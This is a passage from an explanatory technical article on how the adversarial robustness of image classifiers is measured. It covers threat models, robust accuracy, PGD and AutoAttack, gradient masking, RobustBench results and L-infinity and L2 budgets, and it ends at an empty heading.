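# How the robustness of image classifiers is measured across L-infinity, L2, spatial, colour and ImageNet-UA perturbations

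## How robustness to altered images is measured

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "truck". It receives the picture as a grid of numbers, usually three per pixel, for red, green and blue. A neural network turns these numbers into a score for each label, called a logit, and the classifier returns the label with the highest score. People usually judge a classifier by its accuracy on test images it wasn't trained on. Robustness researchers call this clean accuracy, to distinguish it from accuracy on images that someone has altered.

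A classifier can have high clean accuracy and still fail on altered images that look the same to a person. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) took photographs that a network classified correctly and altered them so slightly that the change was hard to see. The network then labelled them all "ostrich". The researchers named such images adversarial examples. Random noise is much less effective. On MNIST, a set of small grey images of handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 to 1, noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable, but 51% still received the right label. Adversarial changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to 0%, because Szegedy and colleagues had searched for the smallest alteration that would make the network output a chosen wrong label.

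*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives several reasons for measuring resistance to such a search. Some systems have real adversaries, such as advertisers trying to evade an ad blocker. An attack also tests the worst case in a way that random trials cannot. If a system fails on one input in a billion, a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of finding a failure, while a directed search may well find one.

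### Threat models, perturbation sets and budgets

A robustness measurement starts from a threat model, which states what the attacker may change in an image, by how much, and with what knowledge of the classifier. Without such limits, an attacker could paste a dog over a cat, and the classifier would be right to change its answer. Carlini and colleagues also include the attacker's goal in the threat model. Most robustness scores assume the easiest goal, which is to cause any wrong label, while a targeted attack has to produce one particular wrong label. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, prefer targeted attacks on ImageNet, a large photograph dataset with many closely related classes, because mistaking a German shepherd for a Doberman may not be a meaningful error.

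A perturbation family is one type of alteration, such as a warp or a colour change. The budget, ε, is the maximum size of the alteration. An image's perturbation set is every altered version that the family allows within the budget. For example, if the family is brightness changes and the budget is 10%, a photograph's perturbation set contains every version from 10% darker to 10% brighter. Budgets for different families have different units, such as brightness or displacement, so comparing them requires a common measure such as LPIPS, a distance computed from a neural network's internal activations.

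The budget should be small enough that the correct label stays the same throughout the set. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), the paper behind a public leaderboard of robust models, uses budgets from earlier work that were chosen with this in mind. If the budget is too large, the test stops making sense. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) point out in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* that an attacker who can change every pixel by more than half of its range can turn any picture into a uniform grey, which no classifier could label.

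### Robust accuracy

Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the classifier still gets right under the worst alteration in the perturbation set. For a classifier $f$ and $n$ test images $x_i$ with correct labels $y_i$ and perturbation sets $S(x_i)$, it is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\;\min_{x' \in S(x_i)} \mathbf{1}\left[f(x') = y_i\right]$$

The term $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 when the predicted label is right and 0 when it is wrong. Because of the minimum, an image scores 0 if the classifier mislabels any version of it in the perturbation set. The set includes the unaltered image, so an image that the classifier mislabels without any perturbation also scores 0.

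Take an invented test set of five images, and a family with only four alterations:

| Image | Original | Brighter | Darker | Shifted left | Shifted right | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | right | right | right | right | right | 1 |
| Truck | right | right | wrong | right | right | 0 |
| Frog | right | right | right | right | right | 1 |
| Ship | right | wrong | right | right | wrong | 0 |
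| Horse | wrong | right | wrong | right | right | 0 |

Clean accuracy is 4 out of 5, or 80%. The classifier is also right in 20 of the 25 cells, again 80%, so an average over the alterations shows no loss. Robust accuracy is 2 out of 5, or 40%, because the classifier gets only the cat and the frog right in every column. Croce and colleagues do use a plain average on their separate leaderboard for common corruptions, which imitate natural damage, because no attacker is choosing the worst case.

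A real perturbation set usually has too many images to test them all. A small colour image of 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers. If each number can change by up to 8 steps in either direction on a scale of 0 to 255, it has up to 17 possible values, and the set can hold 17<sup>3072</sup> images, a number with about 3,780 digits. Croce and colleagues note that finding the exact robust accuracy is intractable in general. Researchers instead run an attack, which searches the set for an image the classifier gets wrong, and count the original images for which the attack finds none.

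In the invented example, an attack that never tried the darker version would miss the truck's failure, and the measured robust accuracy would be 60% instead of 40%. The measured value is an upper bound on the true one, because the failures an attack finds are real and those it misses are counted as successes. Certified methods prove for some images that the set contains no failures. They give a lower bound, which is often well below the true value.

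### Projected gradient descent

The most common attack is projected gradient descent (PGD). It needs a loss, a number that rises as the classifier does worse on the correct label. The usual choice is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to that label. Training lowers the loss by adjusting the network's weights. PGD leaves the weights alone and raises the loss by adjusting the image:

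1. Start from the original image, or from a random point in its perturbation set.
2. Compute the gradient, meaning how much the loss would change for a small change in each pixel value, and take a step in a direction that raises the loss.
3. If the step has left the perturbation set, project the image back to the nearest point inside it.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for a fixed number of rounds, then check whether the label is wrong.

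Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, write one round as

$$x^{(k+1)} = P_S\left(x^{(k)} + \eta\,\nabla L(x^{(k)})\right)$$

where $\eta$ is the step size, $\nabla L$ the gradient of the loss and $P_S$ the projection. For families that do not edit pixel values directly, the same loop can run over other variables, such as the displacements in a warp.

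The number of attack steps affects the score. Mądry and colleagues attacked one network on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes, and held the perturbation budget constant. The network's accuracy was 87.3% on clean images, 56.1% after a single gradient step, 50.0% after seven steps of PGD and 45.8% after twenty. The single-step attack is the fast method that Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy introduced in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014).

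Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They took this as a sign that gradient-based attacks would not find much better solutions, though it doesn't prove that. Croce and Hein later lowered the reported robust accuracy of the group's released CIFAR-10 model from 47.04% to 44.04% using AutoAttack, a fixed ensemble of four attacks that has since become the standard test.

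### Gradient masking

The error can be far larger than three points when the gradient carries no useful information, which is called gradient masking. For example, a defence may round off the pixel values, which makes the gradient zero almost everywhere, or add randomness, which makes any single gradient unreliable.

It can also happen by accident, as in a simple case that Croce and Hein describe. Multiplying all the logits of a network by a large constant changes none of its decisions, because the ranking of the labels stays the same. But on a correctly classified image, the probability of the correct label is now almost exactly 1, and the gradient of the cross-entropy becomes so small that the computer rounds it to zero. PGD then has no direction to move in, so the network looks robust even though the perturbation set contains as many adversarial examples as before.

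Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, and found that seven relied on masked gradients. Using attacks that worked around the masking, they broke six of the seven completely and one partially. In Croce and Hein's later survey, one CIFAR-10 defence, whose own paper had reported a score of 31.4%, scored 89.48% under a single variant of PGD and 0.00% under the full ensemble of attacks.

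Athalye and colleagues also list symptoms, several of which a reader can look for in a published table. A one-step attack should not do better than a multi-step one, and an attack without access to gradients should not beat one with access. Robust accuracy should fall as the budget grows and reach 0% when there is no limit. Random sampling inside the set should not find adversarial examples where the gradient search found none.

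### Adversarial training

The same search can serve as a training method. In adversarial training the network learns from attacked images that an attack generates afresh as training goes on. Mądry and colleagues state the aim as a min-max problem:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{x' \in S(x)} L(\theta, x', y)\right]$$

Here $\theta$ is the network's weights, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over images and their labels. The inner maximisation is the attack, and the outer minimisation is ordinary training. The program takes a batch of images, runs PGD on each against the current network, updates the weights to lower the loss on the attacked images, and repeats with the next batch. Danskin's theorem implies that this update is a descent direction for the whole min-max problem. The theorem's conditions do not strictly hold for real networks, but the loss on attacked images did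 fall steadily when Mądry and colleagues trained this way.

Adversarial training takes a lot of computation and can reduce accuracy on unaltered images. Madry et al.'s CIFAR-10 network needed seven PGD steps before each weight update, and its clean accuracy was 87.3%, compared with 95.2% for the same architecture trained on unaltered images. Robustness also depends on how well the training attack searches for harmful perturbations. When large perturbations were allowed, networks trained on one-step attacks learned to handle those attacks but had no robustness to PGD. Still, when Croce and Hein retested some fifty models from published defences, the most robust ones used variations of adversarial training.

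### What attacker and defender know

In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the model, including its weights, and can compute gradients. A black-box attacker can at most send in images and observe the output, or prepare adversarial examples on a substitute network and hope they transfer. Black-box attacks can be much weaker. Against the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues, seven-step PGD left 50.0% accuracy using the network's own gradients, 64.2% with images prepared on an independently trained copy, and 86.0% with images prepared on a copy with ordinary training. Carlini and colleagues argue for white-box testing on the cryptographic principle that a defence should not depend on the secrecy of its design. Robustness to white-box attacks implies robustness to black-box ones, but not the reverse.

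An attack is known if the defender used it in designing or training the model, and unforeseen otherwise. Most published scores are for known attacks, where training and test use the same family. Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, object that developers rarely know the attacks in advance. Online advertisers, for example, alter the pixels of their ads to defeat blockers trained only on the previous generation of ads. One way to widen the test is to measure union accuracy, the share of images that the model classifies correctly under every attack in a list.

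### Datasets and pixel scales

CIFAR-10 contains 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, 10,000 of them for testing. The standard version of ImageNet has 1,000 classes. Its photographs vary in size, but programs commonly crop them to 224 by 224 pixels, which gives 150,528 numbers per image, 49 times as many as in CIFAR-10. Attacks on ImageNet are therefore slower, and Croce and Hein, for instance, used only 1,000 of its validation images.

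In *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020) used ImageNet-100, a smaller version of ImageNet that keeps every tenth class, ordered by identifier in WordNet, a lexical database of English. The task is easier because there are fewer labels to confuse. A ResNet-50, a widely used network architecture, had a clean accuracy of 89.1% on ImageNet-100 in their tests, compared with 76.1% on full ImageNet in tests by Kaufmann and colleagues. Neither clean nor robust accuracies are comparable between the two datasets.

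The same limit can also look different between papers because they use different scales for pixel values. Image files usually store each value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and many programs divide by 255 to get a range from 0 to 1. Mądry and colleagues give their CIFAR-10 limit as 8, Croce and colleagues write 8/255, and Athalye and colleagues write 0.031. These are the same limit, apart from rounding. A limit on the total change scales in the same way, so 0.5 on the 0-to-1 scale is 127.5 on the 0-to-255 scale. Some papers also divide the total by the number of pixels, which makes the published number far smaller.

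### Five perturbation families

The families differ in what they hold fixed and what they let vary.

- L-infinity holds every pixel value within ε of its original and lets each one change independently inside that band.
- L2 holds down the total change, measured as the square root of the summed squared changes, and lets the attacker spread it over the whole image or concentrate it on a few pixels.
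- StAdv, the attack from *Spatially Transformed Adversarial Examples* (2018), keeps the original appearance and lets the geometry vary, by moving pixels small distances in a smooth pattern.
- ReColorAdv, which Laidlaw and Feizi (2019) introduced in *Functional Adversarial Attacks*, keeps every pixel in its place and lets the colours vary through a single function, so that pixels of equal colour remain equal.
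- ImageNet-UA, the suite of Kaufmann and colleagues, has eight core attacks, each of which fixes a type of distortion, such as snowflakes or wood grain, and lets the attacker tune the settings that generate it.

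## Small changes to every pixel (L-infinity)

Under an L-infinity limit, an attacker may change every number in the image, but no single number by more than ε. The L-infinity norm of a perturbation $\delta$ is the size of its largest single change:

$$\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i|$$

Here $i$ runs over all the numbers in the image, so the red, green and blue values of one pixel count separately. The perturbation set contains every valid image $x'$ with $\|x'-x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon$. At a budget of 8 levels on the 0-to-255 scale, a red value of 100 can become any value from 92 to 108, regardless of how the other values change. The set is a cube centred on the original image, cut off where a value would fall below 0 or rise above 255.

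Changing one value in a CIFAR-10 image by 8 levels uses as much of the L-infinity budget as changing all 3,072 values by 8 levels. An attacker therefore has no reason to leave any value unchanged, and L-infinity attacks typically add faint noise to the whole image.

### The sign step and the clip

Both parts of PGD, the step and the projection, take a simple form here. For small changes, the loss is roughly linear:

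$$L(x+\delta) \approx L(x) + \sum_i g_i\,\delta_i$$

where $g_i$ is the gradient for value $i$. Each change $\delta_i$ appears in only one term and has its own limit, so the attacker can maximise every term separately. That means moving a value up by ε where $g_i$ is positive and down by ε where it is negative. The best step is therefore

$$\delta = \varepsilon\,\operatorname{sign}(g)$$

and it raises the loss by about $\varepsilon\sum_i|g_i|$. The magnitude of $g_i$ plays no part in the choice, because holding back on a value with little influence would not free any budget for the others.

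Goodfellow and colleagues introduced this one-step attack and took its success as evidence that networks behave too linearly to resist it. In a linear model, thousands of tiny changes that all push the loss in the same direction add up to a large effect, whereas the effects of random noise mostly cancel out.

*Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) notes that the one-step attack aims for speed and does not look for the smallest perturbation. Taking several smaller steps and clipping the result works better. PGD on an L-infinity set does the same:

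$$x^{(k+1)} = \operatorname{clip}\left(x^{(k)} + \eta\,\operatorname{sign}\left(\nabla L(x^{(k)})\right)\right)$$

Clipping projects an image onto the permitted set, which means it finds the image in the set with the smallest sum of squared differences from the image being clipped. That sum has one term per value, and each value has its own permitted range, so each term can be minimised separately. Any value outside its range moves to the nearest end, and the rest stay the same. The clip must also keep every value between 0 and 255, as *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) points out.

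Take an invented grey image of three pixels, with a budget of 8 levels and a step size of 5. The attack is already under way, so the current values differ from the originals:

| Pixel | Original | Permitted range | Current | Gradient | After the step | After the clip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 92 to 108 | 105 | +0.50 | 110 | 108 |
| B | 4 | 0 to 12 | 2 | −0.20 | −3 | 0 |
| C | 200 | 192 to 208 | 197 | +0.01 | 202 | 202 |

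All three pixels first move by 5 levels, although the gradient for A is fifty times the gradient for C. Clipping then reduces A's move to 3 levels, which puts it at the edge of its budget, and B's to 2 levels, which makes it black. C keeps its full move of 5 levels. Under the linear approximation, the loss should rise by 3 × 0.50 + 2 × 0.20 + 5 × 0.01 = 1.95.

### Where the limit of 8/255 came from

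The standard limits are 8/255 on CIFAR-10, about 3% of the full range, and 4/255 on ImageNet. Croce and colleagues use both on their leaderboards, with 8/255 also for CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes. On MNIST, Croce and Hein tested at 0.3, or about 76/255, since a white digit on a black background stays readable under much larger changes.

Early experiments used various limits. The survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) cites ImageNet tests of the one-step attack with ε from 2 to 32, all of which produced error rates of around 63% to 69%. Mądry and colleagues then chose 8 for CIFAR-10. The network they released became one of two that researchers commonly used to test new attacks, which probably helped make its limit the standard.

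Researchers justified small limits informally, by appealing to human perception. Goodfellow and colleagues called the perturbation in their main illustration "imperceptibly small", and Mądry and colleagues described adversarial examples as "almost indistinguishable from natural data". Croce and colleagues required only that the label stay the same, which is a weaker condition because a person may notice noise in a blue sky and still recognise the airplane. None of them derived the limit of 8 from an experiment with human viewers.

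### The four attacks in AutoAttack

Croce and Hein built AutoAttack because PGD can fail when a researcher picks a poor step size or when the loss gives a useless gradient. It has no settings to tune. Its four attacks run one after another, each on the images that have survived so far:

- **APGD-CE** is PGD on the cross-entropy loss with an automatic step size. It starts with steps of 2ε, enough to cross the whole set, and halves them if fewer than 75% of recent steps raised the loss or if the best loss has stopped improving. After each halving, it restarts from the best image so far.
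- **Targeted APGD-DLR** runs the same search on a different loss, the difference of logits ratio. It aims in turn at each of the nine wrong labels with the highest scores.
- **Targeted FAB** looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label, instead of the highest loss within a fixed limit. It uses gradients too, but it can work on some networks whose masked gradients stop ordinary PGD.
- **Square Attack** is a black-box attack. It makes random changes, keeps those that help, and stops after 5,000 queries. It uses no gradients, so gradient masking does not mislead it.

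The second loss is unaffected by the scale of the logits, which can make the cross-entropy gradient vanish. For a correctly classified image whose three highest logits are $z_1 \ge z_2 \ge z_3$, the basic version is

$$\text{DLR} = -\frac{z_1 - z_2}{z_1 - z_3}$$

With logits of 5, 3 and 1, this gives −2/4, or −0.5. Multiplying the logits by 1,000 gives −2,000/4,000, which is still −0.5, so the attack follows the same gradient. The targeted version has a slightly different denominator but also cancels the scale.

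Croce and Hein's results for four CIFAR-10 defences show why a single attack is not enough. The first is the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues, and the others are defences from 2019 and 2020. The figures are the accuracy that remained after each attack:

| Defence | APGD-CE | APGD-DLR | FAB | Square | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD adversarial training | 44.75% | 44.28% | 44.75% | 53.10% | 44.04% |
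| Bilateral adversarial training | 59.09% | 33.61% | 31.19% | 64.22% | 29.35% |
| Jacobian regularisation | 2.06% | 0.53% | 58.13% | 71.43% | 0.26% |
| k-Winners-Take-All | 39.99% | 32.34% | 79.28% | 20.44% | 18.50% |

The three gradient-based attacks give nearly the same results on the first network. APGD-CE overestimates the second network's robustness by about 30 points. FAB is weak on the third network and finds no adversarial examples on the fourth, where accuracy stays at its clean value of 79.28%. Square Attack is the strongest attack on the fourth network. Accuracy under the combined attacks is lower than under any single attack because attacks of similar strength often succeed on different images.

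### Which defences RobustBench admits

Even four attacks can overestimate the robustness of some designs. Croce and colleagues therefore accept only networks that generally have non-zero gradients, always give the same output for the same image, and do not run an optimisation loop while classifying. Defences that break these rules often only mask their gradients, and testing them properly requires an attack designed for each one. Croce and colleagues acknowledge that the restrictions could bias the leaderboard and plan to lift them if reliable standard tests appear.

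A new entry also needs a public paper and the trained weights, so the maintainers can run AutoAttack themselves. They may list a model temporarily without its weights, but mark it as unverified.

Researchers can also submit results from adaptive attacks, which target the workings of a particular defence. The leaderboard shows the AutoAttack score next to the "best known" robust accuracy, meaning the lowest that any attack has achieved. AutoAttack prints a warning if Square Attack lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 points after the white-box attacks have finished, which can be a sign of gradient masking. The k-Winners-Take-All defence prompted this warning. Restarting Square Attack 30 times reduced its accuracy from 18.50% in the standard test to 7.40%.

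### Current standings

In April 2026, the leading CIFAR-10 model on RobustBench had a robust accuracy of 73.71% at 8/255 and a clean accuracy of 93.68%. The model is a WideResNet-94-16, a wide version of the ResNet architecture, and comes from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024). Its training set included 300 million synthetic images from a generative model. A 79-million-parameter network from the same paper ranked third, with a robust accuracy of 71.59%.

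Adaptive attacks can change which model ranks first, as the second-place model shows. It is the leading model modified with MeanSparse, which suppresses small variations in a trained network's internal features around their mean. It scores 75.28% under AutoAttack, which would put it first, but 73.10% under a version of APGD that substitutes a usable gradient for the added operation. On CIFAR-100, another MeanSparse model drops from 44.78% to 42.25% in the same way and also ranks second on RobustBench, behind a model with 42.66% whose training set includes 50 million synthetic images.

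Progress on CIFAR-10 has slowed. In late 2020, when RobustBench had 46 entries, the best robust accuracy was 65.87%, about 22 points above the network of Mądry and colleagues. An ordinarily trained network scored 0.00%. The best score has since risen by less than 8 points, and the 2024 model still ranked first in April 2026.

ImageNet scores started lower and have risen further. In 2020, Croce and Hein measured 27.6% robust accuracy at 4/255 for a ResNet-50 with a clean accuracy of 63.4%. By mid-2024, the leaderboard record was about 59.6%. Larger networks contributed to the rise, and Wang (2024), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, singles out work with Swin-L and ConvNeXt-L.

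An overall score can hide large differences between classes. Croce and colleagues broke down the results of L-infinity models on CIFAR-10 by class and found that accuracy suffered particularly badly on deer.

### How much more scale would help

Bartoldson and colleagues asked whether larger networks and more data could close the remaining gap on CIFAR-10. They trained WideResNets with 6 million to 316 million parameters on synthetic datasets of different sizes and qualities, and fitted formulas to the losses. For perfect synthetic data, the formula is

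$$L = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters, $D$ is the number of training images, and the other letters are fitted constants. As $N$ and $D$ grow, the first two terms shrink towards zero and only $E$ remains. Converted to accuracy, this limit is around 90%.

The fitted formulas were useful within the range that Bartoldson and colleagues could test, since they led to the record model and to smaller networks that beat the previous record. The researchers estimate that getting close to the limit would take about 10<sup>30</sup> arithmetic operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end processors, whereas their record model took a little over 10<sup>21</sup> operations. This extrapolation across nine orders of magnitude is uncertain, and it assumes the same kind of network and training method throughout. A more efficient method could need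 far less computation.

### How people do on the same images

To find out why the limit was below 100%, the researchers examined the 2,629 test images that their record-setting model misclassified under AutoAttack. Three team members labelled the attacked versions and then the originals, and GPT-4 also labelled the attacked versions. The three people labelled roughly 64% of the attacked images correctly on average, and each person's accuracy was at least 21% lower than on the originals.

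If people would have labelled the other 7,371 images correctly, their accuracy on the full test set would be 90.46%. GPT-4's would be 85.31%.

People mislabel some of the original images too, since these are only 32 pixels wide. Bartoldson and colleagues therefore used a stricter rule to decide when an attack had spoiled an image. They counted an image as valid if at least two of the four raters gave the original label, or if one rater gave it with high confidence. Under this rule, 727 images were invalid, about 7% of the whole test set. In 39% of these, most raters chose the same wrong label as the model. The rest showed no clear object.

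Invalid images lower the highest score that a model can reasonably reach, but they do not explain why current models are so far below it:

| Test images | Record model | People (estimate) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 10,000 | 73.71% | 90.46% | 16.75 points |
| Without the 727 invalid ones | 79.49% | 96.46% | 16.97 points |

Removing the invalid images raises both scores by about 6 points and leaves the gap almost unchanged. The model still fails on 1,902 attacked images that are recognisable under the researchers' own rule.

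The human figure favours people because the attack searched for images that would fool the network, not the raters. Bartoldson and colleagues say that their numbers do not measure how people would perform under attack. The study was also small, and all three raters knew the research.

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, argue that the gap reflects a deep difference between networks and people. Starting from random noise, they generated images that a network assigned to a class with more than 90% confidence, then measured how many independent directions these images varied in. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the images varied in about 3,060 of the 3,072 possible directions, while natural photographs of one class varied in about 10. If images that the network classifies as "cat" fill nearly the whole space, there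 will be one close to almost any photograph of a dog.

Across 18 networks, those with fewer directions tended to have higher robust accuracy at 8/255, but even the most robust networks had far more directions than natural images do. This is a correlation, and photographs are an imperfect stand-in for everything a person would recognise as a cat, which includes drawings and noisy pictures. Still, the result fits the evidence that models fail on many images whose content remains clear.

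In the human study, adversarial images made against highly robust networks also fooled people. This contradicts the claim by Salvatore and colleagues that the perturbations that fool networks do not fool people. Bartoldson and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which adversarial images made against robust networks fooled people more easily than those made against ordinary ones. This is probably because noise no longer works on a robust network, so the attack has to add or remove features that people also use.

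### What a ceiling near 90% means for the benchmark

A model that agreed with people on every image in the study would be marked wrong on the 727 invalid ones and score about 93%. A higher score would not necessarily be an improvement, because the model would be giving the original label to pictures that no longer show that object. A score of 73.71% is well below 93%, so it still reflects meaningful failure. Differences between models will be harder to interpret as scores approach 90%.

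The ceiling can vary, because AutoAttack produces different images for every model and the 727 come from attacks on just one. A search for changes that confuse people might find confusing versions of other test images within the same limit, which would mean the true ceiling is lower. ImageNet could have a different ceiling because its images are larger and its limit is smaller.

Bartoldson and colleagues suggest removing the images that AutoAttack can make invalid. This would make the scores easier to compare with human performance, but people would have to check new images as models improve. They also call for work on a lasting solution, an attack that can only produce images that still match their labels.

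### What the limit covers and what it leaves out

The L-infinity set describes dense, low-amplitude noise well. It includes every pattern of changes that moves no value by more than ε, such as weak sensor noise, a slight change in overall brightness, or the most harmful combination that an attacker can find.

The L-infinity norm does not depend on how the changes are arranged. Eight-level changes scattered at random have the same norm as eight-level changes that outline a different animal, but only the outline is likely to change what a person sees. An image can therefore stay within the limit and still become invalid.

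The set also leaves out many changes that people barely notice. If a photograph has a sharp edge between black and white, shifting the photograph by one pixel changes some values by 255 levels, about 32 times the CIFAR-10 budget. Brightening a whole picture by 5% of the full range changes values by about 13 levels, which also exceeds the budget. A single speck of dust can exceed it even if the rest of the picture is unchanged. Croce and colleagues therefore treat robustness to small L-infinity changes as necessary but not sufficient, and warn that a good leaderboard score does not guarantee safety in real use.

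## A limit on the total change (L2)

A speck of dust can break an L-infinity limit because that limit applies to each value separately. An L2 limit applies to the image as a whole, so an attacker may make a large change in one place if the rest stays nearly the same. The L2 norm of a perturbation $\delta$ is the square root of its summed squared changes:

$$\|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\sum_i \delta_i^2}$$

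The L2 distance between two images is the ordinary straight-line distance between them, with each image treated as a point that has one coordinate per pixel value. The perturbation set is a ball around the original image, cut off at the ends of the pixel range. Because L2 distance is calculated from the squares of the changes, changing one value by 10 levels uses as much of the allowed distance as changing 100 values by 1 level each.

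### The gradient step and the rescaling

PGD needs a different step and a different projection here. Under L-infinity, every value moves by the full step size, however small its gradient. Under L2, the values share one budget, and the attacker does best by spending more of it where the gradient is larger. As Laidlaw and colleagues note, the best step follows the gradient $g$ itself. For a step of length $\eta$, it is

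$$\delta = \eta\,\frac{g}{\|g\|_2}$$

Dividing by $\|g\|_2$ scales the gradient to length 1, so the step has the same length however steep the loss is. A small step of length $\eta$ raises the loss by about $\eta\|g\|_2$.

If the new perturbation $\delta$ is longer than ε, the projection multiplies it by $\varepsilon/\|\delta\|_2$, which shortens it to exactly ε and keeps its direction. The attack then clips any pixel value outside 0 to 255, which can only bring the image closer to the original.

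Take an invented grey image of three pixels, with an L2 budget of 12 levels and a step length of 5:

| Pixel | Original | Current | Gradient | Step | After the step | After rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 106 | +0.40 | +4 | 110 | 108 |
| B | 60 | 53 | −0.30 | −3 | 50 | 52 |
| C | 200 | 205 | 0.00 | 0 | 205 | 204 |

After the step, the changes from the original are 10, −10 and 5, and their norm is √225, or 15. The projection multiplies each change by 12/15, which leaves 8, −8 and 4. The step did not change pixel C, but the projection moves it back by one level because A and B now use a larger share of the budget.

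### Concentrating or spreading the change

If an attacker changes $k$ values by the same amount $c$, the norm is $c\sqrt{k}$. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) illustrates this with a budget of 1.0 on the 0-to-1 scale, which allows a change of 255 levels in one value, 80 levels in each of ten values, 25 levels in each of 100 values or 8 levels in each of 1,000 values. Turning one colour pixel from black to white exceeds this budget because it changes three values, giving a norm of √3, or 1.73.

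An L2 attack concentrates the perturbation on a few values if their gradients are much larger than the rest, and spreads it out if the gradients are similar. The freedom to do either may be one reason L2 attacks are so effective. Laidlaw and colleagues asked human viewers how visible five families of attack were, and found that L2 attacks were the strongest relative to their visibility, even against networks trained to resist them.

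### Budgets in use

Croce and colleagues set the L2 budget at 0.5 for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, though their published model tables have L2 results only for CIFAR-10. Laidlaw and colleagues use 1.0 on CIFAR-10, which is a much harder test. An adversarially trained ResNet-50 in the RobustBench tables has a robust accuracy of 69.24% at 0.5, while the ResNet-50 that Laidlaw and colleagues trained with L2 attacks has 47.8% at 1.0. The budget is not the only difference, because the two networks come from different training runs.

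ImageNet has no single standard L2 limit, and RobustBench has no L2 leaderboard for it. Cohen and colleagues report results at 0.5, 1.0, 2.0 and 3.0. According to *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026), work on certified robustness commonly uses either 1.0 or 36/255, depending on the method. The limit of 36/255, or 0.14, applies to the total change. If an attacker spreads it evenly over a CIFAR-10 image, each value changes by only 0.65 levels, whereas an L-infinity limit of 36/255 would let each value change by up to 36 levels.

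### Converting between L-infinity and L2

For an image with $n$ values, the two norms satisfy

$$\|\delta\|_\infty \le \|\delta\|_2 \le \sqrt{n}\,\|\delta\|_\infty$$

The norms are equal when only one value changes. The L2 norm reaches its upper limit when every value changes by the same amount. The square root of $n$ is 55.4 for CIFAR-10 and 388 for a 224-by-224 image, which gives these conversions:

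| Dataset | Limit | Converted to the other norm |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | L-infinity, 8/255 | L2 norm of 1.74 if every value changes fully |
| CIFAR-10 | L2, 0.5 | 2.3/255 per value if spread evenly |
| CIFAR-10 | L2, 1.0 | 4.6/255 per value if spread evenly |
| ImageNet | L-infinity, 4/255 | L2 norm of 6.1 if every value changes fully |
| ImageNet | L2, 3.0 | 2.0/255 per value if spread evenly |

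The standard L-infinity and L2 limits for CIFAR-10 each allow some changes that the other rules out. Changing every value by 8 levels stays within the L-infinity limit but gives an L2 norm 3.5 times the permitted 0.5. Changing a single value by 127 levels stays within the L2 limit but is 16 times the L-infinity limit. Random noise drawn uniformly between −8 and +8 levels has an L2 norm of about 1.0, so most changes within the L-infinity limit exceed the L2 limit.

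An L2 ball fits inside the L-infinity set only if its radius is at most 8/255, or about 0.03, and it contains the whole L-infinity set only if its radius is at least 1.74. The L2 budgets of 0.5 and 1.0 fall between these values, so neither set contains the other.

Like the L-infinity limit, the L2 limit excludes small movements of an image's content. Shifting a straight vertical edge between black and white by one pixel in a CIFAR-10 image changes 96 values by the full range. The L2 norm of this change is √96, or about 9.8, nearly 20 times the RobustBench budget.

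### L2 budgets on the 0-to-255 scale

The 2019 version of the ImageNet-UA paper, by Kang, Sun and colleagues, gives L2 budgets from 150 to 4,800. The L-infinity budgets in the same table run from 1 to 32, so the L2 budgets are on the 0-to-255 scale. On the 0-to-1 scale, 4,800 becomes 18.8.

The scale is obvious when the budget is large. On the 0-to-1 scale, the greatest possible distance between two 224-by-224 images is 388, the distance from solid black to solid white, so a budget of 4,800 would set no limit. Small budgets are easier to misread because they are plausible on either scale. In the code that Kang and colleagues released for the 2019 version, the smallest CIFAR-10 budget is 40, which is below the maximum distance of 55.4 on the 0-to-1 scale but is equivalent to 0.16 on that scale.

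Kang and colleagues also list the best accuracy that any of their adversarially trained networks achieved at each budget on ImageNet-100:

| Budget as printed | On the 0-to-1 scale | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 0.59 | 85.0% |
| 300 | 1.18 | 83.5% |
| 600 | 2.35 | 79.6% |
| 1,200 | 4.71 | 72.6% |
| 2,400 | 9.41 | 59.1% |
| 4,800 | 18.8 | 19.9% |

Even after conversion, these figures are not comparable with leaderboard scores, because the attacks were targeted and ImageNet-100 is easier than full ImageNet.

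### Current results under attack

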